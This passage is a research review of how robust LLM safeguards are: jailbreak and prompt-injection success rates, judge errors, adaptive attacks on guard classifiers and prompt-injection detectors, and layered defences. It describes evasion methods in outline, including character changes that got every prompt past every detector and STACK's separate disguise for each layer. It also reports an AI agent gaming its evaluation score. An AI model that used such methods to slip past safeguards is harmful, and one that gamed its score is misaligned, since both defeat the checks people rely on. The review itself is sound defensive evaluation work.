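| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
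| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | GCG | 36% | not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Templates | 86% | 21.2 |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | GCG | 67% | 189.0 |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | Templates | 83% | 24.5 |

GCG used 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack used only 2.8 times as much. Part of that contrast arises because the totals include the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that processes every answer. Against the smallest target, the judge uses nearly all the computation in the template attack. The ASRs also support the contrast, though, since templates still succeeded on 94% of the requests against the larger model.

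Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model slightly harder to attack with templates and much easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, which the strings found by GCG don't resemble. Testing a defence against only one kind of attack can therefore miss that it has become weaker against another.

Averages over a mixed set of requests can also mislead. On the safety-trained model, the computation needed to break half the requests differed by a factor of about five between categories, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. More computation doesn't always raise the ASR. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ASR levelled off at 15% because further optimisation on the smaller model no longer produced prompts that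 worked on the larger one.

None of these attacks adapted to a particular defence, and none of the targets had a safety classifier in front of it. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about guard models, but the same measurements would work for them.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence can protect a system by making attacks expensive, not only by making them fail. Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical. They gave their attacks large budgets to test whether a defence works at all, and they don't consider a defence truly secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day. How much protection the expense provides depends on the attacker, because a cost that deters someone who wants a scam email won't deter a group trying to build a weapon.

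### The cost of a success

A simpler measure divides the average budget spent per request by the ASR. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive it as follows. If an attacker spends b on average on each of N requests, the total cost is N × b and the number of successes is N × ASR. Dividing one by the other gives the expected cost per success:

cost per success = b / ASR

Miah and colleagues trained language models to reason about a user's intent before answering, then tested them with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the training cut the ASR from 90.8% to 38.3% and raised the average number of attempts per request from 3.5 to 8.0. The number of attempts per success therefore rose more than fivefold, from 3.9 to 20.9, while the ASR fell by a factor of 2.4. The ASR alone misses part of the defence's effect because it counts a success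 on the first attempt the same as one on the tenth.

The number of attempts per success depends on when the attacker gives up. In the earlier example, where half the requests have p = 2% and half can't be broken, an attacker who tries each request once needs an average of 100 attempts per success. With a limit of 100 attempts per request, the average rises to 165, and with a limit of 1,000 it rises to 1,050. The defence is the same in each case, but attackers with higher limits make more attempts on the requests that can't be broken. Two figures for attempts per success are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same limit.

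The measure is also unstable when successes are rare. The largest improvement Miah and colleagues report is a 122-fold rise in cost for an attack called ICON. With the defence in place, ICON succeeded on two of 120 requests, an ASR of 1.7%. A third success would have reduced the factor to roughly 80.

### How the judge distorts the rate

Testers can verify some successes directly. If an injected instruction was meant to delete a file, they can check whether the file is gone. But few research teams can read thousands of answers to see whether each gives real help with a harmful request, so most use an automatic judge, which makes mistakes.

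The translation attack's ASR of 96.0% came from a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Their other judges differed in more than strictness. A trained classifier gave the translation attack 62.7% and the fictional-story attack zero, while the language-model grader gave them 2.7% and 37.3%. Without human labels for the individual answers, nobody can say how much of this disagreement is error and how much reflects different definitions of success.

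Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm from the judge, just as they raise the chance of a real success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would still have a reported ASR of 63% after 100 attempts per request. Actual error rates can be far higher. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones, the best balance among the candidates tested. The benchmark therefore grades systems against a fixed reference and doesn't treat its rates as precise.

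*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges perform under attack, using 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings support this reading.) On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance. This is partly because the sample contains none of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The finding therefore applies to answers that one judge had already flagged, which are the answers that determine an ASR.

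A search can make the problem worse by favouring answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. The paper followed several attacks as they progressed and found that people did not rate the later answers as more harmful. It also corrects ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N sampling from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction is rough because it ignores that a request with ten flagged answers is more likely to include a real success than a request with one, and it doesn't add back successes that the judge missed.

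Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of 400 and one of 330. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. The team that developed JADES also built the first set, so its lead on the second is more persuasive.

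High agreement with people can hide a judge's errors. The JailbreakBench judge, which prompts a language model for a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set. Only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that called every answer a failure would have scored 78%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel out, so it would report an ASR of 26% when the true figure was 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong.

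Even the best judge becomes unreliable when an attack gets many attempts. At a false alarm rate of 5.8%, an attack that never worked would appear to break 45% of requests within ten attempts, if the errors were independent. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when every other judge had mislabelled an answer, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. This is a particular concern in tests of guard models, because a judge similar to the guard may miss the same harmful answers, and the test would then miss real successes.

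Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did for every answer their grader flagged, so false alarms explain little of the high ASRs in either study. However, Hughes and colleagues counted partial information as a success, a looser standard than Anthropic's requirement of at least half the usual detail. Checking by hand also left some errors in place, because Hughes and colleagues' program could stop working on a request after a false alarm. If a person later rejected the answer, the request counted as unbroken, even though more attempts might have broken it.

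## How much do adaptive attacks raise success rates on available guard models?

In three studies of single guard models that outsiders can download or query, adversarial search raised the attack success rate (ASR) by between about 3 and 75 percentage points. These results are hard to compare across guards because the studies gave the attacker different access, used different prompts and defined success differently.

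### Failures without any search

Young's comparison of guard models gives a baseline on fixed prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, and eight other guards also dropped, with the smallest drop being 6.5 points for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2. But accuracy also counts the harmless prompts that a guard correctly allows, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed everything would therefore fall from 38% to 7% accuracy, although it caught no attacks in either set.

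Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the harmless ones, which is enough to estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because a guard may have allowed anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90–91% | 29–36% |
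| WildGuard 7B | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(Young's list of sources includes 100 further harmless prompts that the stated totals leave out. This calculation follows the totals.)

The larger Llama Guard did about equally badly on both sets, so its reported drop of 26 points comes from the mix of prompts. Its score may be low partly because many of the public prompts are role-play jailbreaks, while Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful subject matter. The three guards at the top of the table, by contrast, lost much of their ability to detect attacks. The smaller Llama Guard may have caught the most new prompts of the five, but it also misclassified 36% of the harmless ones.

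A static test on new prompts and a test with an adaptive attacker measure different weaknesses. A guard can miss an unfamiliar kind of request that wasn't designed to evade it, and it can fail under adversarial search even on familiar subjects. *When Benchmarks Lie* treats the two tests as complementary checks to run before deployment. Many evaluations still include only static attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors that also covers Prompt Guard 2 and a Llama Guard model, gives the attacker no feedback and leaves adaptive attacks to other work.

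An attack's success against language models poorly predicts its success against filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested known jailbreaks on several filters. One attack, labelled "Adaptive" but not adapted to the filters, succeeded on 99% of requests against the language model Qwen2.5-7B, but almost none of its prompts got past OpenAI's filter or Llama Guard. Another, AutoDAN, succeeded on 17% of requests against Llama 2, yet 57% of its prompts got past OpenAI's filter and 35% got past Llama Guard.

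### Altered prompts against six detectors

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors: Microsoft's Prompt Shield, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, two versions of a detector from the security company Protect AI, NVIDIA's NeMo Guard and a detector from Vijil. The test set had 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. An attack succeeded if the detector labelled the altered prompt harmless.

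Hackett and colleagues ran a static attack that applied twelve fixed changes to the characters in the prompts, regardless of how the detector responded. They also ran eight existing search programs that replace or misspell words and use the detector's response to choose the next change. Five of the detectors returned a confidence score to guide the search, while Prompt Shield returned only a verdict.

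The effect of the word-level search varied widely. Averaged over the eight programs, it raised the share of injections that passed the second Protect AI detector from 16% to 68%. For Prompt Guard the share rose only from 0.2% to 3%, and for Prompt Shield it rose from 41% to 63%. On jailbreaks, Prompt Shield's miss rate rose from 10% to 13%, or about two more prompts out of 78. Hackett and colleagues suggest that changing a few words has less effect on jailbreaks because they are longer and more complex.

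The fixed character changes often did better than the word-level search. On average, they got 70% of injections and 73% of jailbreaks past Prompt Guard, which the search barely affected. Feedback does little to help a search that can only make changes the detector handles well. The detectors' weakness was in how they processed unusual characters, so a search that only swaps ordinary words would never find it.

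These averages understate what a persistent attacker could do, since an attacker would keep only the method that works. The most effective of the twelve character changes got every prompt past every detector. It required no search, so anyone who had read about it could have used it.

Hackett and colleagues did some checks to see whether the altered prompts still worked, but call for more rigorous ones. In at least one of their published examples, a swapped word also weakened the request, so some prompts counted as successes may have lost part of their original purpose.

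Because Prompt Shield gives no score, Hackett and colleagues also used the scores of the second Protect AI detector to decide which words mattered most, then changed those words in prompts sent to Prompt Shield. The ASR on injections rose by about six points on average. On jailbreaks, the effect ranged from two fewer successes to three more, depending on the program. This suggests that one detector's scores can help an attacker against another, but the gain was small.

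The products may have changed since these tests. Hackett and colleagues first told the vendors about the techniques in February 2024 and finished the disclosures in April 2025.

### Search against prompt-injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues gave their search much more freedom. A language model could rewrite the whole injection, and it received the detector's confidence score and verdict after each attempt. They tested the second Protect AI detector, Prompt Guard 2, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard, a detector designed to reduce false alarms. All four are built to detect prompt injections, not requests for dangerous information.

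The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles tasks such as reading messages and booking travel. Each of the 80 cases paired a user's task with a hidden instruction to do something else. An attack succeeded only if the hidden instruction got past the detector and the agent carried it out.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded in 94% of cases against Prompt Guard, compared with 26% for a fixed template supplied with AgentDojo. The success rate rose from 15% to 90% against Protect AI, from 28% to 90% against Model Armor and from 0% to 71% against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues summarise the search's success rates against the first three as above 90%.

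Without any detector, the template succeeded against the same agent in 30% of cases and the search succeeded in all of them. Prompt Guard therefore stopped few of the static attacks, so it was already a weak defence before the search raised the success rate to 94%. PIGuard is the clearest example of a misleading static test, because it stopped the template every time but failed against the search in 71% of cases.

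PIGuard's advantage over the other three is probably real. With 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval for ASR is about 60% to 80% for PIGuard and about 81% to 95% for a detector with a measured ASR of 90%. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when no attack was present, from 74% without a detector to 39%. Protect AI's detector also reduced it to 39% while stopping far fewer attacks, and Prompt Guard left it almost unchanged at 72%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their limited robustness if they were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

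Attack success also depends on the agent's own resistance. When GPT-5 Mini replaced Gemini as the agent, the template never succeeded, even without a detector. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The static results alone therefore can't show whether any of the detectors added protection for GPT-5 Mini.

Attackers can break these detectors without seeing their scores. Contestants in the human competition described earlier had no access to detector scores and still produced 123 successful injections against the detectors under the strictest setting. Score access surely helped the automated search, but the study doesn't show how much, because it has no automated run with verdict-only access.

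### What detectors still stop

Nasr and colleagues write that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they call them "useful–but limited". Their figures support this for some detectors. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the template succeeded in 35% of cases without a detector and 1% with PIGuard. Copying an old injection from the internet is much more like using that template than like running an 800-query search.

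The detectors also made successful searches longer. Against Gemini with no detector, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. With a detector, the median ranged from 21 for Prompt Guard to 46 for PIGuard, which is still little work for a program. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they understate the extra effort, particularly for PIGuard.

Results from a larger contest are more favourable to one kind of detector. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. They knew which defence they faced and how it worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the email had escaped detection, but they could not see the assistant's answer. An attempt succeeded if the email passed the detector and made the assistant send a particular message.

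Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks. A language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. Abdelnabi and colleagues had set the classifiers' thresholds to keep the false positive rate below 5% on test data. That limit is generous for an email product, where it could mean blocking one ordinary message in twenty.

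Even with the detectors catching 99.4% of attacks, 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of including at least one that passed. But passing wasn't enough to win, and the attacks that the detectors missed were much less likely to trigger the assistant's email tool than the ones they caught. Many participants had apparently disguised their instructions so well that the assistant no longer followed them.

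In later work with automated attackers, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive results than Nasr and colleagues did. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, they tested seven defences, including Prompt Guard and PIGuard, with six adaptive attacks. The attacker could see what the agent did but not the detector scores. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most successful static attack against each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

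That comparison uses different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the more resource-intensive adaptive attacks on only 40. They chose those 40 from cases where a static attack had already worked on the undefended model, so some of the increase may come from choosing easier cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

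In *Claudini*, an AI agent designs the attack algorithm, whereas people designed the algorithms in the studies above. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing white-box attacks, a program for scoring new ones and a fixed computing budget. In each of 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new version of the algorithm, ran it and studied the result.

The target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open guard model, which reads a written policy and reasons before giving a verdict. Each algorithm searches for a short string to add to a harmful request so that the guard skips its reasoning and labels the request safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

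The best existing method succeeded on 19 of the 40, an ASR of 47.5%. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on 32, or 80%. In a separate run, the agent started again without seeing the other run's results and produced an algorithm that succeeded on 30, or 75%.

Forty requests leave a good deal of uncertainty. By the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a percentage, the 95% confidence intervals are:

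| Algorithm | Successes | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| Agent's algorithm, weaker run | 30 of 40 | 75.0% | 59.8% to 85.8% |
| Agent's algorithm, stronger run | 32 of 40 | 80.0% | 65.2% to 89.5% |

The improvement from 47.5% to 80% is 32.5 points, with an interval of roughly 11 to 50 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. They aren't quite independent because both algorithms faced the same 40 requests. A paired comparison would need the result for each request.

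The intervals also don't account for how the researchers chose which algorithms to report. For each run they picked the version with the highest ASR on the 40 test requests, and when the best of many versions is picked this way, part of its lead is usually luck. The existing method was the best of 33, so it had a similar advantage. The similar result from the second run is better evidence that the improvement is real.

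An attacker could realistically get white-box access to this guard because it can be downloaded, but would still have to know or guess the policy that a particular company gives it, since the gradients depend on all the text the guard reads. Each attack needs little computation. Its budget of 3 × 10^17 operations would take one NVIDIA A100 processor about 16 minutes at peak speed, and probably less than an hour in practice.

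*Claudini* measured only the guard's verdict, not whether a guarded model would answer, so the 80% figure does not estimate how often someone could get weapons instructions from a complete system. It also does not show that one string works on many requests. The budget applies to each attack, which suggests that each request got its own search.

### Should automated research be a minimum test?

*Claudini* argues that a new defence must at least withstand attacks developed by AI agents for a claim of robustness to be credible. Existing attacks with their usual settings are a weak test, because the agent beat all of them mainly by combining their parts and adjusting their settings. The paper reports no fundamentally new ideas from the agent and treats its results as a lower limit on what such agents can do. If recombining published methods adds more than 30 points, a defender who tests only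 the published versions will underestimate the risk.

The method also worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt-injection test, algorithms that the agent had developed on unrelated models reached an ASR of 100%. The best existing method reached 82% after automatic tuning.

However, the agent needs supervision. Late in one run against the guard, it started gaming the score, for example by trying many random starting points until one happened to do well. Its score on the practice request improved greatly, but the gain did not carry over to the test requests. A company that automated such a test and checked only the practice score would learn little about its guard.

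Passing the test would also not show that a guard is robust, because the search in *Claudini* covers only one family of attacks, short strings found with gradients, and people find many attacks of other kinds. Nasr and colleagues likewise call automated tests in general necessary but not sufficient. The proposal is sound as a minimum requirement, since developers have white-box access to their own guards and the search takes little computation.

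### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results on single guards. Each percentage is the share of attacks that succeeded. Young's figures are the miss rates calculated above.

| Guard and study | Attacker's access | Test set | Counted as a success | Static baseline | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Young) | One try, no feedback | 800 public and 135 new harmful prompts | Guard misses the prompt | 9–10% public, 64–71% new | Not tested |
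| Protect AI v2 (Hackett and colleagues) | Score | 476 injections | Guard passes the prompt | 16% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard, first version (Hackett and colleagues) | Score | 476 injections | Guard passes the prompt | 0.2% | 3% |
| NeMo Guard (Hackett and colleagues) | Score | 78 jailbreaks | Guard passes the prompt | 13% | 65% |
| Prompt Shield (Hackett and colleagues) | Verdict only | 476 injections | Guard passes the prompt | 41% | 63% |
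| Prompt Shield (Hackett and colleagues) | Verdict only | 78 jailbreaks | Guard passes the prompt | 10% | 13% |
| Protect AI v2 (Nasr and colleagues) | Score | 80 agent cases | Agent obeys the injection | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Nasr and colleagues) | Score | 80 agent cases | Agent obeys the injection | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Nasr and colleagues) | Score | 80 agent cases | Agent obeys the injection | 28% | 90% |
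| PIGuard (Nasr and colleagues) | Score | 80 agent cases | Agent obeys the injection | 0% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (*Claudini*) | White-box | 40 weapons requests | Guard passes the prompt | 48% (best existing search, not a static attack) | 80% |

Readers can't rank the guards from this table. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard has an ASR of 3% in one study, and the second has an ASR of 94% in another, even though the second did much better on Meta's own benchmark. The gap more likely comes from the attacks than from a difference between the versions. Hackett and colleagues changed individual words in existing prompts, while Nasr and colleagues had a language model write new injections from scratch.

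The reported rates also depend on how each paper defines success. An altered prompt that passes the guard but no longer works counts as a success for Hackett and colleagues and as a failure for Nasr and colleagues. The static baselines in AgentDojo are low partly because Gemini ignored the template in 70% of cases with no detector present. Subtracting the baseline from the result under search therefore doesn't isolate the effect of search on the detector.

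The figures also summarise the attacks differently. Hackett and colleagues' figures are averages over eight programs, some of them weak, while *Claudini* reports the best of 100 versions. Guards also block different amounts of harmless traffic, and a guard with a lower threshold will look more robust in a table that leaves out false alarms.

Faults in the test setup can inflate the measured attack success rate. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) warns that an automated attacker's score may count cases where the guard was offline, or where an error let the prompt through unchecked. Such failures are a real weakness in a product, but they are not evidence of whether the classifier can recognise the attack.

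Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the guards faced the same cases and attacker, but small differences still mean little. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 81% of cases against Protect AI's detector and 75% with no detector. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues had excluded some cases that the detector made impossible, and results varied considerably between runs of the search.

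## Do several safeguards in a row multiply the protection?

A prompt to a well-guarded AI system has to get past an input classifier, then the model's own training to refuse, then an output classifier. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and the usual argument for it is that the layers' miss rates multiply. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and their errors are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this calculation and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

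If the layers don't fail independently, the guarantee is much weaker. *SAGE* (2026) proves that the layers together miss no more attacks than the best layer misses alone, which here is 10%. The true miss rate could therefore be a hundred times the advertised one.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose two layers check the same inputs and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as:

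p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' errors. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when ρ is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4, and 10% when ρ is 1. If ρ were negative, the pair would miss fewer attacks than multiplication predicts. Something like this happened in the email contest described earlier, where attacks that escaped the detectors were less likely to make the assistant act.

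Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test set had 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Combining one of the judges with a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the combination missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

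Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang measures a pair by the number of independent layers that would give the same result. Any two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers under the stricter way of counting misses. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1 layers.

A layer whose errors are independent can still miss many harmful actions. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas its rules weren't written for. Also, nobody in Yang's study was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

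### Why layers miss the same attacks

Some attacks are harder to recognise than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap in the judges' errors, depending on how difficulty is measured.

Another likely cause of shared misses is that developers often train guard models on the same public collections of attacks, or build them from the same few language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer on general benchmarks, especially if they have the same developer or architecture. When they were wrong, more accurate models also agreed more often. If guard models follow this pattern, replacing two weak layers with two strong ones will reduce misses by less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest.

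Training classifiers to resist attacks can give them similar weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), ordinary classifiers had almost unrelated weaknesses, but classifiers trained on adversarial examples had similar ones, and attacks transferred between them more easily.

Many optimised attacks fail on a second model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes prompts that exploit something common in training data, which tend to work on many models, from prompts that exploit one model's quirks. Most attacks found with the gradient-based method GCG are of the second kind. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) gives an extreme example from guard models that read images. Images optimised against one guard worked on it 76% to 86% of the time, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on guards with different image-processing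 components. Those attacks caused false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks that make guards miss harmful content.

Low transfer of attacks between layers protects a layered system if the attacker has to rely on a single trick, but much less if one prompt can contain a different trick for each layer.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Miss rates and correlations between safeguards' errors are measured on a particular set of attacks. In Yang's test, seven of the 560 actions got past both the rules and the judge. An attacker who finds one of those seven can use it repeatedly, with a miss rate of 100%. Even perfectly independent errors make such inputs rarer but don't rule them out.

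Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a layered defence against a search that had information about which safeguards were in place. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small 2023 language model that refuses few requests, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests in each of three runs. The attack success rate (ASR) was 74% with no safeguards and 3% with only an eight-billion-parameter guard model. One other safeguard, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt, cut the ASR to 65%. The remaining five made no measurable difference.

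Stacking the six weaker safeguards lowered the ASR to 57.3%, from 64.7% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack of seven had an ASR of 2%, barely lower than the 3% for the guard model alone.

They also tried to predict each stack's ASR by counting the requests on which the search had beaten every member separately. For the six weaker safeguards this gave 47%, ten points too low, and they conclude that testing layers separately makes a stack look safer than it is. But chance in the search could produce much of that gap. Two runs against the unprotected model had a correlation of only 0.62. Each run succeeded on 74% of requests, but by the formula above both would succeed on only about 67%, so counting shared successes would give a figure about seven points too low even with no safeguard to beat.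 The comparison with the best single member avoids this problem.

The extra layers made the system much less useful to ordinary users. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8%, the model with the guard refused 26%, and the full stack refused 83%.

Almost all the protection came from one layer, and how well that layer worked depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19% of requests succeeded against the guard, even though the search budget was one-thirtieth as large.

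### What an attacker learns from a block

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 10 chance of beating each of three layers. An attacker who sees only whether the whole system failed has to beat all three in the same attempt. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000, so a blind search takes 1,000 attempts on average.

If the system reveals which layer blocked, the attacker can solve one layer at a time. Beating the first takes about ten attempts. The attacker keeps what worked and spends about ten more on each of the others, which makes about 30 in total. (The exact average is 28, because the attempt that beats one layer also counts as an attempt at the next.)

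| Layers | Chance of beating each layer | Average attempts, all at once | Average attempts, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | about 30 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | about 40 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | about 300 |

A fourth layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by ten if the search is blind, but adds only ten attempts if the attacker can see which layer blocked each one.

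These figures assume that attempts are independent, that the layers' errors are independent, and that the attacker can work on one layer without undoing progress on another. Real systems can be easier or harder to attack than these figures suggest. If one disguise beats every layer, a blind search needs only ten attempts. If each change for a later layer has a 50% chance of undoing the solution to each earlier layer, the layer-by-layer total rises from 30 to about 70.

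### The STACK experiment

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness on a complete system. The team, from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, placed an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Their best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, prompted with a few worked examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a guard model Google built from Gemma 2.

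The test requests came from ClearHarm, a set of questions with no plausible innocent purpose about causing harm with weapons. An answer counted as a success only if a language-model judge gave it top marks for being specific and convincing. A strong existing attack, which rephrases requests using persuasion techniques, had 40 tries at each request and an ASR of 0%. STACK, an attack aimed at the whole system, had an ASR of 71%. It finds a separate disguise for each layer and combines them in one prompt.

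The attacker in this test couldn't see scores or query the layers separately, but could tell which layer had blocked a prompt. Each system refused 15% of harmless queries, far more than would be acceptable in most products, so the classifiers' thresholds favoured the defender. But 71% was the best result from four finished versions of the attack. The disguises also interfered with each other and sometimes distracted the guarded model from the question. Without the classifiers, STACK succeeded less often than the persuasion attack.

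McKenzie and colleagues also developed disguises on a substitute system and transferred them to the target, with an ASR of 33%. This attack needed no feedback from the target about which layer had blocked an attempt. The researchers did use access to the target's individual classifiers to save time when choosing disguises, but they argue that an attacker could make the same choice by trying combinations on the whole system. They also say that the transferred attack would fail against an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it.

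The computing cost was about $1,000 for the direct attack and $30 for the transferred one, not counting earlier experiments.

In their summary of the work, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues say that knowing which layer blocked a request was critical to STACK's success. The simple arithmetic supports this, but the results don't show how much that knowledge helped. The persuasion attack wasn't designed for a layered system, and the transferred attack differed from the direct one in training data and access to scores as well as feedback. Repeating the same attack with only that information hidden would measure its effect directly.

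### Making a layered system harder to take apart

In the version of the study published at the AAAI conference in 2026, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look alike, whichever layer caused it, for example by having the guarded model write the refusal. Response times can also reveal the layer, because a prompt blocked at the input gets a faster response. Running every prompt through all the stages would hide this difference, but the system would then generate answers that it never shows.

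They also found that Claude Opus 4's output showed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer the same information about GPT-5 from indirect signs. Attacks on individual components exposed weaknesses in both systems.

Uniform refusals don't stop attacks developed on a substitute classifier. To counter these attacks, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping the classifiers and closely related models out of public releases and moderation services, and making the classifiers different from anything an attacker could download. Training on private data or starting from an unreleased model could help. These measures are worthwhile, but perfect concealment is unlikely, since attackers have often extracted secrets from computer systems by timing the systems' responses.

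### Do different kinds of safeguard help?

The best evidence for using diverse safeguards comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads Claude Sonnet 4's internal activations, with two external classifiers, which read the text. They used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, and set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

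The probe's scores correlated less with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave a substantially lower ASR than either had alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe probably adds more because it reads activations instead of text.

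Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights in each average to minimise the ASR on the test data, which biases the reported ASR downward. However, equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. The correlation they report measures how similarly the classifiers rank attacks, not how often both miss the same one, so it can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses.

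Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind. They used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a Gemini model. The combination had a lower error than either alone on fixed test sets and used Gemini for less than 10% of prompts, although the margins of error were wide. Their error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

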